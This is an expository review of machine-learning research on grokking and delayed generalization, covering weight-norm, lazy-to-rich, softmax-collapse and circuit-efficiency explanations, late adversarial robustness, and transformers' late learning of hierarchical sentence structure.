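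For the film reviews, Liu and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read, to decide whether a review was positive or negative. Chance is therefore about 50 percent. They describe the signal of delayed generalization as weak, with a less abrupt rise than on arithmetic or MNIST. The network had a weight decay of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001. If standard-sized weights are about right for this task, the waiting-time formula gives ln 6 / 0.001, or about 1,800 steps, which is the right order of magnitude. However, the comparison network, which showed no delay, had both standard starting weights and no weight decay, so these two runs cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

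The molecule experiment differs from the others. The network predicted polarizability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons. Polarizability is a continuous quantity, so the task has no accuracy or chance level. Applying the near-chance condition would require a baseline, such as the error from always guessing the average polarizability. Liu and colleagues also used no weight decay in this experiment. The delay still required enlarged starting weights, but the formula cannot explain why it ended, and they infer that something else in training moved the network towards a better solution.

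The size of the training set mattered as much as the starting weights. With large datasets, the test and training losses had similar curves, and oversized starting weights no longer produced a delay. On MNIST, no weight norm gave a good result below a minimum number of images, which is similar to the critical dataset size in the previous section. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) gives a similar account of a network trained on data from a simplified model of a magnet. The delay depended on a combination of weight decay and large starting weights, and disappeared with default starting weights and no decay.

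### Removing the delay from arithmetic

Transformers grok arithmetic from a standard initialization, so if the account is right, something must make their weights too large during training. Liu and colleagues tracked the weight norm of a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The norm rose, peaked while the network fitted its training examples, and fell below its starting value when the network generalized.

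Liu and colleagues explain the rise by the quality of the representation, the lists of numbers into which the network turns its inputs. These lists start out random, so the later layers have to treat each of roughly p² pairs of numbers as a separate case, where p is the modulus. If the lists instead reflect the order of the numbers, the later layers only have to tell apart a number of sums proportional to p. A norm that suits the random representation can therefore be too large for the good one. MNIST differs because the raw pixels are already a good representation. When Liu and colleagues blended the images with an artificial version in which every pixel of a 2 has the value 2, the blend hardly affected either loss. They estimate that a better representation makes the difference between 95 and 100 percent accuracy on MNIST, and between guessing and a perfect score on arithmetic.

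To remove the delay, they started the transformer at 0.8 times the standard norm and rescaled its weights after every step to keep the norm constant. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. This is stronger evidence than the matching curves because they changed the norm and the delay nearly vanished. But it fits both readings of w_c, as a threshold or as a value near which learning is fast. One of the paper's authors wrote in the LessWrong discussion that they would be surprised if fixing the norm helped much in training large language models, though they had not thought about it much.

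### Two-stage learning in deeper networks

Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, also induced the delay on MNIST, using the method of Liu and colleagues, including squared-error loss, small training sets, and starting weights eight times the standard size. They added a comparison of depths, with networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers. With 5,000 training images, test accuracy rose later in deeper networks. With 7,000, the 4-layer network learned without a notable delay, while test accuracy in the 8- and 12-layer networks rose in two jumps, the first alongside training accuracy and the second after training accuracy had saturated.

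That second jump is delayed generalization, but it doesn't meet the near-chance condition, since the network already classified many unseen digits correctly. The single late rise on smaller training sets comes closer to the strict sense of the term.

The strength of weight decay had the following effects:

| Weight decay | 2,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | did not generalize | generalized without a delay |
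| 0.01 | late rise | late rise |
| 0.05 | two jumps | two jumps |

The first column roughly fits the waiting-time formula, since the weakest decay may have needed more than the 100,000 steps allowed. The second column does not fit, because the weakest decay produced no delay when it should have produced the longest.

The settings also match the worked example above, with a factor of 8, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01. Decay alone would take 208,000 steps to bring the weights down to standard size, but the networks generalized within 100,000. After 100,000 steps, decay alone would have left the weights at about 2.9 times the standard size. The Goldilocks zone may begin about there. The optimizer may also have shrunk the weights faster than the formula assumes. Fan and colleagues name Adam as the optimizer, and if weight decay enters Adam as a penalty in the loss, Adam rescales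 it along with the rest of the gradient.

Fan and colleagues doubt that the weight norm is a good indicator of generalization. When they trained the same network on two amounts of data, the norm followed nearly the same smooth path in both runs, although the two runs generalized at very different times. By contrast, the feature rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a layer's outputs occupy, fell when test accuracy rose, and it fell twice in the two-stage runs. This shows that one can't tell from the norm curve alone when a network generalizes, but it doesn't refute Liu and colleagues. Their Goldilocks zone widens as the dataset grows, so two networks with the same norm at the same step can be on different sides of its edge.

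*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the 12-layer experiment and found that the rank of the weights themselves also fell as the network generalized. It suggests that weight decay is the cause, since strong decay pushes networks towards low rank. If so, the changes in rank and norm are both effects of weight decay, and the rank is the easier one to read.

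### Late robustness in image classifiers

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, found a delay without enlarging the starting weights. The delay is in accuracy on adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. After each training step, they generated new adversarial examples from the test images and measured the network's accuracy on them. They call a late rise in this accuracy delayed robustness.

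In their main example, an 18-layer convolutional network with standard starting weights and no weight decay learned to sort small color photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset into ten classes. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose early, but accuracy on the attacked images began to rise only after about 10,000 steps and had almost caught up by 200,000 steps. Humayun and colleagues saw the same pattern in smaller convolutional networks, in MNIST networks trained on 1,000 images with a weight decay of 0.01, and in a transformer that predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text. When they enlarged the starting weights of an MNIST network eightfold, accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images rose late.

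The late rise in adversarial accuracy is probably real, although such a rise can be an artifact of the attack used. The usual attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which can be too small to follow in a very confident network, so an attack may fail on a network that is still easy to fool. Humayun and colleagues therefore also used AutoAttack, a set of attacks that other researchers built to measure robustness more reliably, and robustness to it rose late too. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also used AutoAttack and reports late robustness in an MNIST network, a Shakespeare model and a language model with 160 million weights.

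The late rise in performance on attacked images is delayed generalization to a harder, related test. It is not grokking in the strict sense, because the networks did well on held-out images from their training task long before the rise. The distinction matters for the title's claim that deep networks "always" grok, because researchers can much more easily find some ability that arrives late if they can choose the test after seeing the training run.

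The claim also depends on leaving out batch normalization, which rescales the values inside each layer using the average and spread of the current batch. Humayun and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all modern high-performing networks use it. When they added it, delayed robustness did not occur or came much later. So although the starting weights were standard, the networks were not quite the ones practitioners use.

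Weight decay explains this effect poorly. Most of the experiments used none, and in the MNIST networks, raising it from 0 to 1 delayed robustness, whereas the waiting-time formula predicts that more weight decay shortens the delay before ordinary generalization. In a convolutional network, weight decay sped up the underlying change at some strengths and slowed it at others.

Humayun and colleagues look for the cause in the network's geometry. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input. They count how many boundaries between regions pass close to a given image and call this the local complexity. During training, this count typically falls, rises until the network fits its data, and then falls again. In the second fall, the boundaries move away from the images and gather where the network switches from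 one class to another, so small changes to an image have a more predictable effect on the output. The second fall always came before the late rise in robustness or test accuracy.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) objects that the measure needs tuning for each type of network and applies only to activation functions made of straight pieces, though Humayun and colleagues did use an approximate version on transformers with a smooth function. *GrokAlign* (2025) offers a more specific condition based on the Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. Its theorems imply that a robust network needs a Jacobian of a particularly simple form at the training examples, and that training produces this form only if something stops the Jacobian from growing without limit. Weight decay does this only sometimes, so the paper penalizes the Jacobian directly. Humayun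 and colleagues say they do not know why the boundaries begin to move so late in training.

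## Delays that arise without weight decay

The best-known grokking run, on division modulo 97, used no weight decay, and neither did most of the image classifiers that became robust late. Explanations in which weight decay favors the general solution therefore don't cover these cases. The main alternatives involve how much a network's internal features change early in training and how computers round very small numbers. Delays also occur in models too simple to contain competing circuits.

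### From lazy to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic with squared-error loss and no weight decay. It generalized late, and its weight norm rose during training. They explain the delay by a change in what the network learns. Early on, its weights move so little that its output is almost a linear function of them:

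f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ denotes the starting weights, and the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a fixed set of features, the quantities the network computes from its input. Training in this regime is called lazy because the network only reweights the features it had at random initialization. In rich training, the features change. A lazy network can fit its training data with unsuitable features, but it then does badly on new examples until it learns better ones.

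Kumar and colleagues analyzed this delay in a network that has to learn the square of one hidden direction in a D-dimensional input. Each unit outputs h + (ε/2)h², where h is its weighted input, so ε sets how strongly the starting features represent squares. A lazy network needs about D²/(2ε) examples to generalize, while one that learns the hidden direction needs a number proportional to D. With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, the lazy network needs about 10,000 examples and the other needs some multiple of 100. They expect a delay when the number of training examples is between these two amounts, because the lazy solution generalizes poorly but there is enough data to learn a better one. With enough data, the training and test losses fall together.

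They controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. If α is large, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so the training loss falls before the features have changed. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. Lowering α also eliminated grokking in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had analyzed. On this view, oversized starting weights delay generalization because they make a network lazy. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) likewise treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point that smaller starting weights or larger targets can prevent.

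These experiments show that a delay can occur without a falling weight norm. The polynomial example uses plain gradient descent, so adaptive optimizers such as Adam can't be the general cause either. The experiments are less informative about circuit efficiency, which assumes a loss that larger logits always reduce. Squared error doesn't work that way, because an output can overshoot its target. Kumar and colleagues also define grokking as training loss falling much earlier than test loss, so their cases need not meet the near-chance condition. The training loss also can't have reached exactly zero during the delay, because without weight decay there would then be no gradient to change the features.

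### Early and late preferences

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that such a transition can be sharp. They studied networks with large starting weights and a small weight decay, so their result is a different explanation of the delay, not an example of delay without decay. Their networks are homogeneous: multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Scaling the weights therefore never changes which answer gets the highest score, so a network can represent the same classifiers at any norm. They conclude that the Goldilocks zone of Liu and colleagues has to be explained by how training proceeds.

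Suppose that the starting weights are α times some fixed set and that the strength of weight decay is λ. Decay shrinks the norm exponentially, as in the waiting-time formula of Liu and colleagues, while the direction of the weights hardly changes. As long as the norm is large, a tiny change of direction fits the data, so the network stays lazy. This advantage runs out after a training time of about

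t = (1/λ) ln α

Soon afterwards, the network moves towards the solution with the largest margin for its norm, where the margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest other score. In one run on addition modulo 97, the learning rate was 0.002 and the weight decay 0.0001, so the timescale of the delay, 1/(learning rate × weight decay), was five million steps. The network grokked in the strict sense, fitting its training data within a million steps, staying near chance on the rest of the data, and generalizing after roughly ten times as long.

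Lyu and colleagues also built a dataset on which the early solution generalizes and the late one does not. A network trained on it reached perfect training and test accuracy, then suddenly lost much of its test accuracy, which they call misgrokking. The late phase therefore favors a large margin for a given norm, whether or not that solution generalizes. This property is nearly what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. The two accounts describe the same final solution, but Lyu and colleagues also give a reason why training first reaches a different one, which Varma and colleagues had left open.

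Without weight decay, the network still eventually generalized perfectly, but no longer abruptly. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) similarly describes weight decay as triggering or accelerating the move from lazy to rich training.

### Laziness in small transformers

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, question whether this explanation carries over to transformers. When Kumar and colleagues changed the output scale α, they divided the learning rate by α², which keeps step sizes comparable under squared error and plain gradient descent, where the gradient grows with α². But AdamW already divides each gradient by its typical size, so the correction changes the step size. It also changes weight decay, which common implementations multiply by the learning rate. Doubling α cuts both to a quarter, and by the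 waiting-time formula that alone would make the delay four times as long.

Singh and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113. With the corrected learning rate, a larger α lengthened the delay, as Kumar and colleagues had found. With a constant learning rate, a larger α instead made the network generalize earlier. They also found that the network's internal representations changed continuously during training, which is hard to reconcile with a long lazy phase. The objection is good for transformers trained with AdamW, but it doesn't apply to the two-layer networks trained with plain gradient descent.

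The same study shows how much the delay depends on architecture. Layer normalization rescales the list of numbers at each position to a standard size. Singh and colleagues inserted it at different places and averaged over five random starting points:

| Where they applied layer normalization | Effect on generalization |
|---|---|
| Input to the MLP | fastest |
| Inputs to both the MLP and attention | second fastest |
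| All inputs to attention | slightly faster than without normalization |
| Only the inputs that decide where attention looks | none within 10,000 epochs |

The first three versions and the unnormalized network all ended with the periodic structure of the rotation method, so normalization changed how soon it developed. Singh and colleagues suggest that the MLP can use the size of its input as a shortcut for memorizing. In the unnormalized network, removing the size information during memorization sharply raised the training loss, and this sensitivity fell as the network generalized. Normalizing the MLP's input removes this shortcut. This is consistent with the efficiency account, which doesn't say how fast each circuit develops, but the account could not have predicted the order in the table.

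### Rounding errors that halt training

Many networks without weight decay never generalize. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that rounding errors stop many of these networks from learning, which would weaken the evidence that weight decay is necessary. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, sums the exponentials of all the logits. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much below one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer's logit is far enough ahead, the wrong answers' terms are rounded away and the right answer's probability becomes 1. The loss is then exactly zero, and so is the part of the gradient that would strengthen the right answer. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

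*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts the threshold at a margin of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, where the network gives the wrong answers a combined probability of about one in 16 million. In 64-bit arithmetic, the threshold is 36.7.

Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When they trained on 40 percent of the addition table, test accuracy never rose. With more data, it rose until collapse set in, and it rose further when they computed the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic. Setting the right answer's gradient to zero stopped generalization in much the same way. They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with StableMax, a function that grows only linearly. With this change alone, networks grokked on 40 percent of the table without any regularization, while their weight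 norm increased substantially.

They trace the collapse to the incentive to enlarge logits, which is also the starting point of the efficiency account. Soon after the network fitted its training data, its updates pointed mostly in the direction that scales up the existing weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9 (1 means identical directions). When they removed this component from each gradient, a transformer learning subtraction reached 100 percent test accuracy within 400 steps, without a period of overfitting. Weight decay counteracts this scaling, so they argue that its main roles are to prevent the scaling and the rounding errors that follow.

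However, StableMax changes the loss as well as the rounding, so either change could explain why a network generalizes with it. Barron and colleagues wrote an exact version of the softmax loss that only removes the rounding error. On a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, a network trained with the standard loss reached 61 percent test accuracy before a spike in the loss cut it to 23 percent. With the exact version, the network continued to 85 percent. This is more direct evidence that rounding error does harm, though the network still did not generalize fully. On addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1, the exact loss raised average test accuracy from 94 to 100 percent, and StableMax reached 97.

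Barron and colleagues also explain the spikes. When every example in a batch is past the threshold, the gradients nearly vanish, and so does Adam's running estimate of their size. If a few examples then fall back below the threshold, their gradients return, and Adam divides them by a tiny number and takes a very large step. In networks with layer normalization before the output and no weight decay, such a spike enlarges the weights, which reduces the effect of later steps and can help the network generalize. Prieto and colleagues suggest that spikes may also keep a network from collapsing fully, which would explain some grokking without weight decay. Neither paper analyzes the division run, which used half the table, but Prieto and colleagues note that networks can grok without regularization on larger datasets.

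Because of softmax collapse, a failure to generalize without weight decay is weaker evidence that weight decay selects the general solution. None of the networks trained without weight decay in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* generalized, and softmax collapse may be why they stalled. It is probably less relevant to language models, since Barron and colleagues say that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

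### Linear models and Gaussian processes

Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, found a delay in a model with no hidden layers, trained by gradient descent without weight decay. The model sorts points into two classes by the sign of w·x + b. The true boundary passes through the origin, so the learned boundary is off by |b|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the weight norm. Late in training, b is determined by the support vectors, which are the training points nearest the boundary. If one class has more of them, b settles near half the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts. With 400 support vectors in one class and 300 in the other, that is ½ ln(400/300), or about 0.14.

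The error shrinks only because ‖w‖ grows, and ‖w‖ grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, so the predicted time to generalize is exponential in the final value of b. On ordinary test points, accuracy reached 100 percent within about 100 epochs. On test points packed close to the boundary, it fell to 50 percent and took 100,000 epochs or more to recover. Vedantam and colleagues acknowledge that they do not observe grokking in its usual form, and the delay depends on choosing a harder test, as it did for late robustness. Still, the example shows that a rising norm can end a delay.

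By contrast, Miller and colleagues found settings where grokking depended on regularization. Their linear regression had two training points, one useful feature and three decoys, with starting weights of 0.9 on each decoy and 0.0005 on the useful feature. They saw delayed generalization, or grokking, with weight decay but not without it. They also used Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between points and have only a few adjustable numbers that define similarity. Training a Gaussian process balances the fit to the data against a penalty on complexity, and grokking disappeared from their classification tasks when they removed the penalty. In a regression on a sine wave, they saw grokking from only one of three starting points, where the model already fitted the data in a needlessly complex way.

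Miller and colleagues propose that a delay occurs when complex solutions that fit the data are easy to reach from the start, simple ones are hard to reach, and a penalty slowly moves the model from the complex solutions to the simple ones. This explanation follows the efficiency account but replaces circuits with solutions and the weight norm with any measure of complexity. They don't claim that it covers every case, since Kumar and colleagues found a delay without a penalty. Their evidence from Gaussian process classification is also limited, because training changes the measure of complexity as well as the model.

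*Grokking beyond the Euclidean norm of model parameters* (Junior, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) extends the idea to sparsity, where most weights are zero, and to low rank, where a weight matrix has few independent directions. A preference for either property can produce a delay in place of a preference for a small weight norm. These cases can overlap, though, because ordinary weight decay can also produce grokking when the solution that generalizes is sparse. Lyu and colleagues prove this for one kind of layered linear model and give a similar example for filling in a low-rank table of numbers.

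### What is left of the efficiency account

Circuit efficiency remains the best explanation of ungrokking, the loss of a learned rule after further training on too little data. The lazy-to-rich account doesn't explain why a network that has learned the rule, and so already has the right features, would lose it. Rounding errors are also an unlikely cause, since Barron and colleagues list Varma and colleagues among those who used 64-bit arithmetic to avoid them. So with the usual classification loss and weight decay, a difference in efficiency is probably enough to move a network from one solution to another. In shallow networks trained with squared error, the change of features is the better explanation. Prieto and colleagues add that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in those settings, so these counterexamples may not extend to deeper networks.

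The best defense of the efficiency explanation against runs with rising norms is that efficiency compares circuits at equal logit size, while total norm can rise simply because the logits are growing. Prieto and colleagues cite theorems showing that homogeneous networks trained without decay keep increasing their margin relative to their norm, even after training accuracy reaches 100 percent. This amounts to a preference for efficient solutions, which Varma and colleagues had already speculated gradient descent might have. Weight decay would then speed up and sharpen a selection that happens anyway, which fits what Lyu and colleagues saw when they removed it. This argument doesn't cover squared error, and testing it requires direct measurements of both circuits in runs without decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal relationship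 between weight norm and delayed generalization as unclear.

Three experiments could separate the explanations:

| Experiment | Result that would favor efficiency | Result that would favor a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the norm each circuit needs for equal logits in runs without weight decay | the circuit that takes over needs the smaller norm | a less efficient general circuit takes over |
| Change the output scale but keep the step size and weight decay comparable | the critical dataset size stays the same | the delay grows with the scale, as laziness implies |
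| Remove weight decay after the network has fitted its data, using the exact softmax loss | generalization comes much later or not at all | the delay hardly changes, so decay had mainly prevented rounding errors |

The first experiment is feasible only on tasks such as modular addition, where researchers know the general algorithm well enough to isolate its circuit.

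## Late learning of hierarchical sentence structure

A network that groks modular addition replaces memorized answers with a rule. On language tasks, a network can instead learn one rule that gives correct answers on new sentences, then much later switch to a different rule that fits the same training data. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found this switch in small transformers and named it structural grokking in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*.

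### Two rules for forming a question

English turns many statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "don't", to the front. If a statement contains two auxiliaries, a learner needs a rule for which one to move. The linear rule moves the first one. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, so it depends on how the words group into phrases.

| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
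|---|---|---|
| The dog does chase the cats that do sleep. | Does the dog chase the cats that do sleep? | Does the dog chase the cats that do sleep? |
| The dog that doesn't bark does chase the cats. | Doesn't the dog that bark does chase the cats? | Does the dog that doesn't bark chase the cats? |

Both rules give the same result for the first statement. In the second, "that doesn't bark" belongs to the subject, so the first auxiliary is the wrong one to move. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, cite evidence that children consistently follow the hierarchical rule, although they have probably heard few sentences that rule out the linear one (some linguists dispute this). Chomsky argued from this that people have an inborn bias towards hierarchical syntax. Researchers use the same test to find out which rule a neural network learns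 when its training data fit both.

The standard dataset, by McCoy, Frank and Linzen, has 100,000 training examples. In half of them the network has to turn a statement into a question, and these statements are all like the first one in the table or simpler. In the other half it only has to copy the statement. Some of the copied statements are like the second one in the table, but their question forms never appear in training. One test set contains new examples of the training kinds. The other, the generalization set, contains 10,000 questions from statements like the second one. Most papers score only the first word of the question, which is one of four auxiliaries, so guessing gives about 25 percent. A network that follows the linear rule scores 100 percent on the first test set and 0 percent on the generalization set.

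### The delay

Murty and colleagues trained transformers on three tasks:

- **Question formation**, as above.
- **Tense inflection.** The network rewrites a past-tense sentence in the present. "The dogs near the cat slept" becomes "sleep" if the verb agrees with its subject and "sleeps" if it agrees with the nearest noun. In the training sentences, both nouns call for the same form.
- **Bracket matching.** The network predicts which of 20 kinds of closing bracket comes next in strings nested up to ten deep. The generalization set contains patterns of opening and closing that never occur in training.

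They used networks of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, with ten random starting points for each depth, and trained for 300,000 steps (400,000 for brackets). *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) used a batch size of eight on the same question data. At that batch size, 300,000 steps are 24 passes through the training set. The division run that made grokking famous needed about 110,000 passes, so a long delay does not require thousands of passes.

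On all three tasks, accuracy on the generalization set kept improving long after in-domain accuracy saturated. Earlier researchers stopped training when in-domain accuracy peaked. At that point, the average generalization accuracy of Murty and colleagues' networks was a little under 40 percent on questions and 50 percent on tense. By the end of training, it was a little under 90 percent on questions and 80 percent on tense, and several runs were nearly perfect. Stopping early is therefore one reason previous studies concluded that transformers learn only the linear rule.

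Structural grokking meets the first of the three conditions for grokking in the strict sense, because performance on the training data saturates. It doesn't meet the second, because the network soon does well on unseen sentences of the training kinds and starts well below chance on an out-of-domain test. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found that all their question-formation runs on the original data reached 0 percent on the out-of-domain test after the training loss converged, which means the networks were consistently applying the linear rule. The third condition, a late rise in performance, is met only on that test.

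Structural grokking is therefore delayed generalization, but it starts from a different point than the arithmetic runs do. Before the change, the network already forms new questions correctly, so it has learned more than its training answers. Qin and colleagues' description of the change as a transition from one general rule to another fits this evidence better than Murty and colleagues' description of it as a shift from memorization to generalization.

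First-word accuracy is also a lenient score, because a network can pick the right auxiliary and still get the rest of the question wrong. DuSell and Cotterell report that networks in earlier work typically produced the complete hierarchical question 0 percent of the time. They built transformers in which one attention layer operates a stack, a last-in, first-out memory that suits nested phrases. Their best version gave the whole correct question 32 percent of the time on average, without training far past convergence. The ordinary transformer leaned towards the hierarchical rule on the first word and the linear rule on the whole sentence. The best stack transformer still followed the linear rule on a version of tense inflection.

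### Depth and weight norm

Networks of intermediate depth generalized best on questions and tense. Murty and colleagues counted the runs at each depth that eventually passed 80 percent on the generalization set, and found few or none among the shallowest and deepest networks. This pattern may also explain some earlier failures, because those studies used either one to three layers or twelve. With only ten runs per depth, the best depth is uncertain. If the true success rate were 70 percent, there would still be about a 15 percent chance that five or fewer of ten runs succeeded.

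Murty and colleagues then asked which internal measurement could identify the best depth. They took three measurements every 3,000 steps for the shallowest network, the best one, and the deepest one with at least one successful run:

| Measurement | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm, divided by the number of layers | size of the weights | rose at every depth |
| Attention sparsity | how narrowly attention concentrates on a few words | rose at every depth |
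| Tree-structuredness | how closely a network that combines words along a tree can imitate the transformer | rose at every depth and was highest at the best one |

The shallow networks ended with the largest weight norms and the sparsest attention, yet never generalized hierarchically. The paper's introduction contradicts this, stating that both measures increase with depth, but the norm does not single out the intermediate depth either way. Tree-structuredness did single it out on both tasks. This evidence is suggestive but thin, since it covers only three depths per task, and it does not show that the measure can predict when a particular run will switch rules. The trees also moved towards correct syntax in every network, including those that never generalized.

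The rising norm conflicts with Liu and colleagues' account, in which a delay ends when weight decay has brought an oversized norm down to a suitable value. Weight decay was probably too weak to have that effect here. Ahuja and colleagues trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001 and mention no weight decay. At that learning rate, even a decay of 0.01, a common default, would remove only about a quarter of each weight over 300,000 steps.

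A rising total norm does not rule out circuit efficiency as an explanation. But Varma and colleagues' reason for expecting the general circuit to become more efficient does not apply here. Unlike a memorizing circuit, the linear rule stores no examples and correctly answers every new training question, so adding such questions does not increase the norm it needs. Whether the hierarchical rule needs a smaller norm than the linear rule is an empirical question, and Murty and colleagues measured only whole networks, not a separate circuit for each rule.

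### Training objectives

Transformers trained to produce only the question often keep the linear rule. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives, using five random starting points for each, on English and German questions, tense inflection, passive sentences and a simple agreement task, in which the network only has to choose the verb form that fits the subject. Nearly all the networks reached close to 100 percent in-domain. On the generalization sets they differed widely:

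| Objective | What the network has to predict | Hierarchical generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Language modeling | every word of the statement and the question | high on all five tasks |
| Sequence-to-sequence | the question, after a separate network reads the statement | high only on tense |
| Prefix language modeling | the question, with one network for both sentences | high only on passives at the default settings |
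| Classification | one label, such as the auxiliary to move | no perfect run on any task |
| Cloze completion | blanked-out words, such as auxiliaries | no perfect run on any task |

Language modeling was the most reliable training objective, though it averaged only about 75 percent on English questions and tense, with some runs reaching 100 percent and others falling well short. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one word at a time, learned the hierarchical rule for questions with language modeling but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective.

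Ahuja and colleagues suggest that predicting every word rewards a network for learning phrase structure. To predict "does" after "the dog that doesn't bark", it helps to know that the subject is "the dog", whether or not the sentence later becomes a question. Training only on the question rewards this less. However, prefix language modeling with a suitable attention pattern matched full language modeling on German questions and passives. With 12 layers, it reached 60 percent on English questions, with three perfect runs out of five. Predicting the statement's words therefore helps but isn't always necessary.

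The sequence-to-sequence network's success on tense is probably spurious, because the first noun in that dataset is always the subject, so a network can choose the right verb form without using phrase structure. Ahuja and colleagues found that the network's tree-structuredness stayed low throughout training. They also trained a simple classifier to predict each word's grammatical category from the network's internal representations. It was about 50 percent accurate, compared with 99 percent for the language model's representations.

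### Two rules inside one network

Ahuja and colleagues looked for the two rules inside a six-layer language model with 48 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention layers. They froze the weights, gave each head an on-off switch, and trained the switches to keep as few heads as possible. They did this with three different goals and applied each to a network that had trained for 15,000 steps and scored 30 percent on the generalization set:

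| Goal for the remaining heads | Generalization accuracy |
|---|---|
| Do well on the training data | 23 percent |
| Do well on 100 examples from the generalization set | 100 percent |
| Do well on the training data and badly on those 100 examples | 0 percent, with in-domain accuracy still at 100 percent |

So the same weights contained one subnetwork that followed the linear rule and another that followed the hierarchical rule. When they repeated the search at each stage of training, the linear subnetwork appeared at about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one at about step 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5 percent. This resembles the hidden progress that Nanda and colleagues measured in modular addition, except that here both subnetworks remained until the end of training.

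The pruning method could have created the rules it seemed to find, because it uses the hierarchical answers to choose among 2⁴⁸ combinations of heads. Pruning a randomly initialized network found neither rule, but this is weak evidence because a random network has few useful parts to combine. In a more convincing control, Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 training examples that only the hierarchical rule fits. The network generalized perfectly within a few thousand steps, and the search found no linear subnetwork under any of 128 settings. Likewise, adding examples that only the linear rule fits left no hierarchical subnetwork. The ambiguity of the data therefore seems to produce both subnetworks. It remains unexplained why networks with a single head per layer reached about 70 percent on the generalization set, even though the search on average found neither subnetwork in them.

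### Description length

The linear rule looks simpler, so it is puzzling that networks end up with the hierarchical one. Ahuja and colleagues argue that the hierarchical rule is simpler when a learner has to account for whole sentences. They compared grammars for the simple agreement task, where a grammar is a set of rules, each with a probability, for generating sequences of word categories such as "singular noun". By Bayes' rule, a grammar's probability given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data. Taking negative logarithms turns this into a length:

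description length = −log p(grammar) − log p(data | grammar)

The first term is the length of the grammar's description. In Ahuja and colleagues' prior, each extra symbol or rule halves the grammar's probability, and specifying what each rule produces lowers it further. The second term is the length of the data's description once the grammar is known, so it is small if the grammar fits well. A grammar that lists every sentence fits the data closely but has a long description.

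They compared four grammars on a dataset with 120 sentence types, that is, distinct sequences of categories, and on one with 12:

| Grammar | Cost of grammar, 120 types | Cost of data, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: verbs agree with their subjects | 367 | 639 | **1,006** | 203 |
| Linear: verbs agree with the nearest noun | 619 | 616 | 1,235 | 220 |
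| A list of all the sentence types | 4,567 | 574 | 5,141 | 311 |
| Any category can follow any other | 58 | 2,297 | 2,355 | **172** |

With 120 types, the hierarchical grammar has the shortest total. It needs 38 rules, while the linear grammar needs 63, because building sentences strictly from left to right requires repeating rules for each place where a phrase can occur. With 12 types, a grammar that ignores agreement has the shortest total. Transformers followed the same pattern. Those trained on 120 types chose the verb form that agrees with the subject nearly 100 percent of the time, while those trained on 12 types did so about half the time, which shows no preference for either rule.

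This is a correlation across two datasets, and it depends on counting each sentence type once. The transformers trained on 50,000 sentences, or about 400 per type. Repeating the data multiplies the description length of the data but not of the grammar, so the linear grammar's slightly better fit matters more with each repetition. By the figures in the table, the linear grammar would overtake the hierarchical one after 11 repetitions, and the plain list would beat both after 94. Ahuja and colleagues count types, following earlier work on how children might learn grammar, but a transformer's loss counts every sentence. They also varied the prior in 49 combinations, but this does not address the problem.

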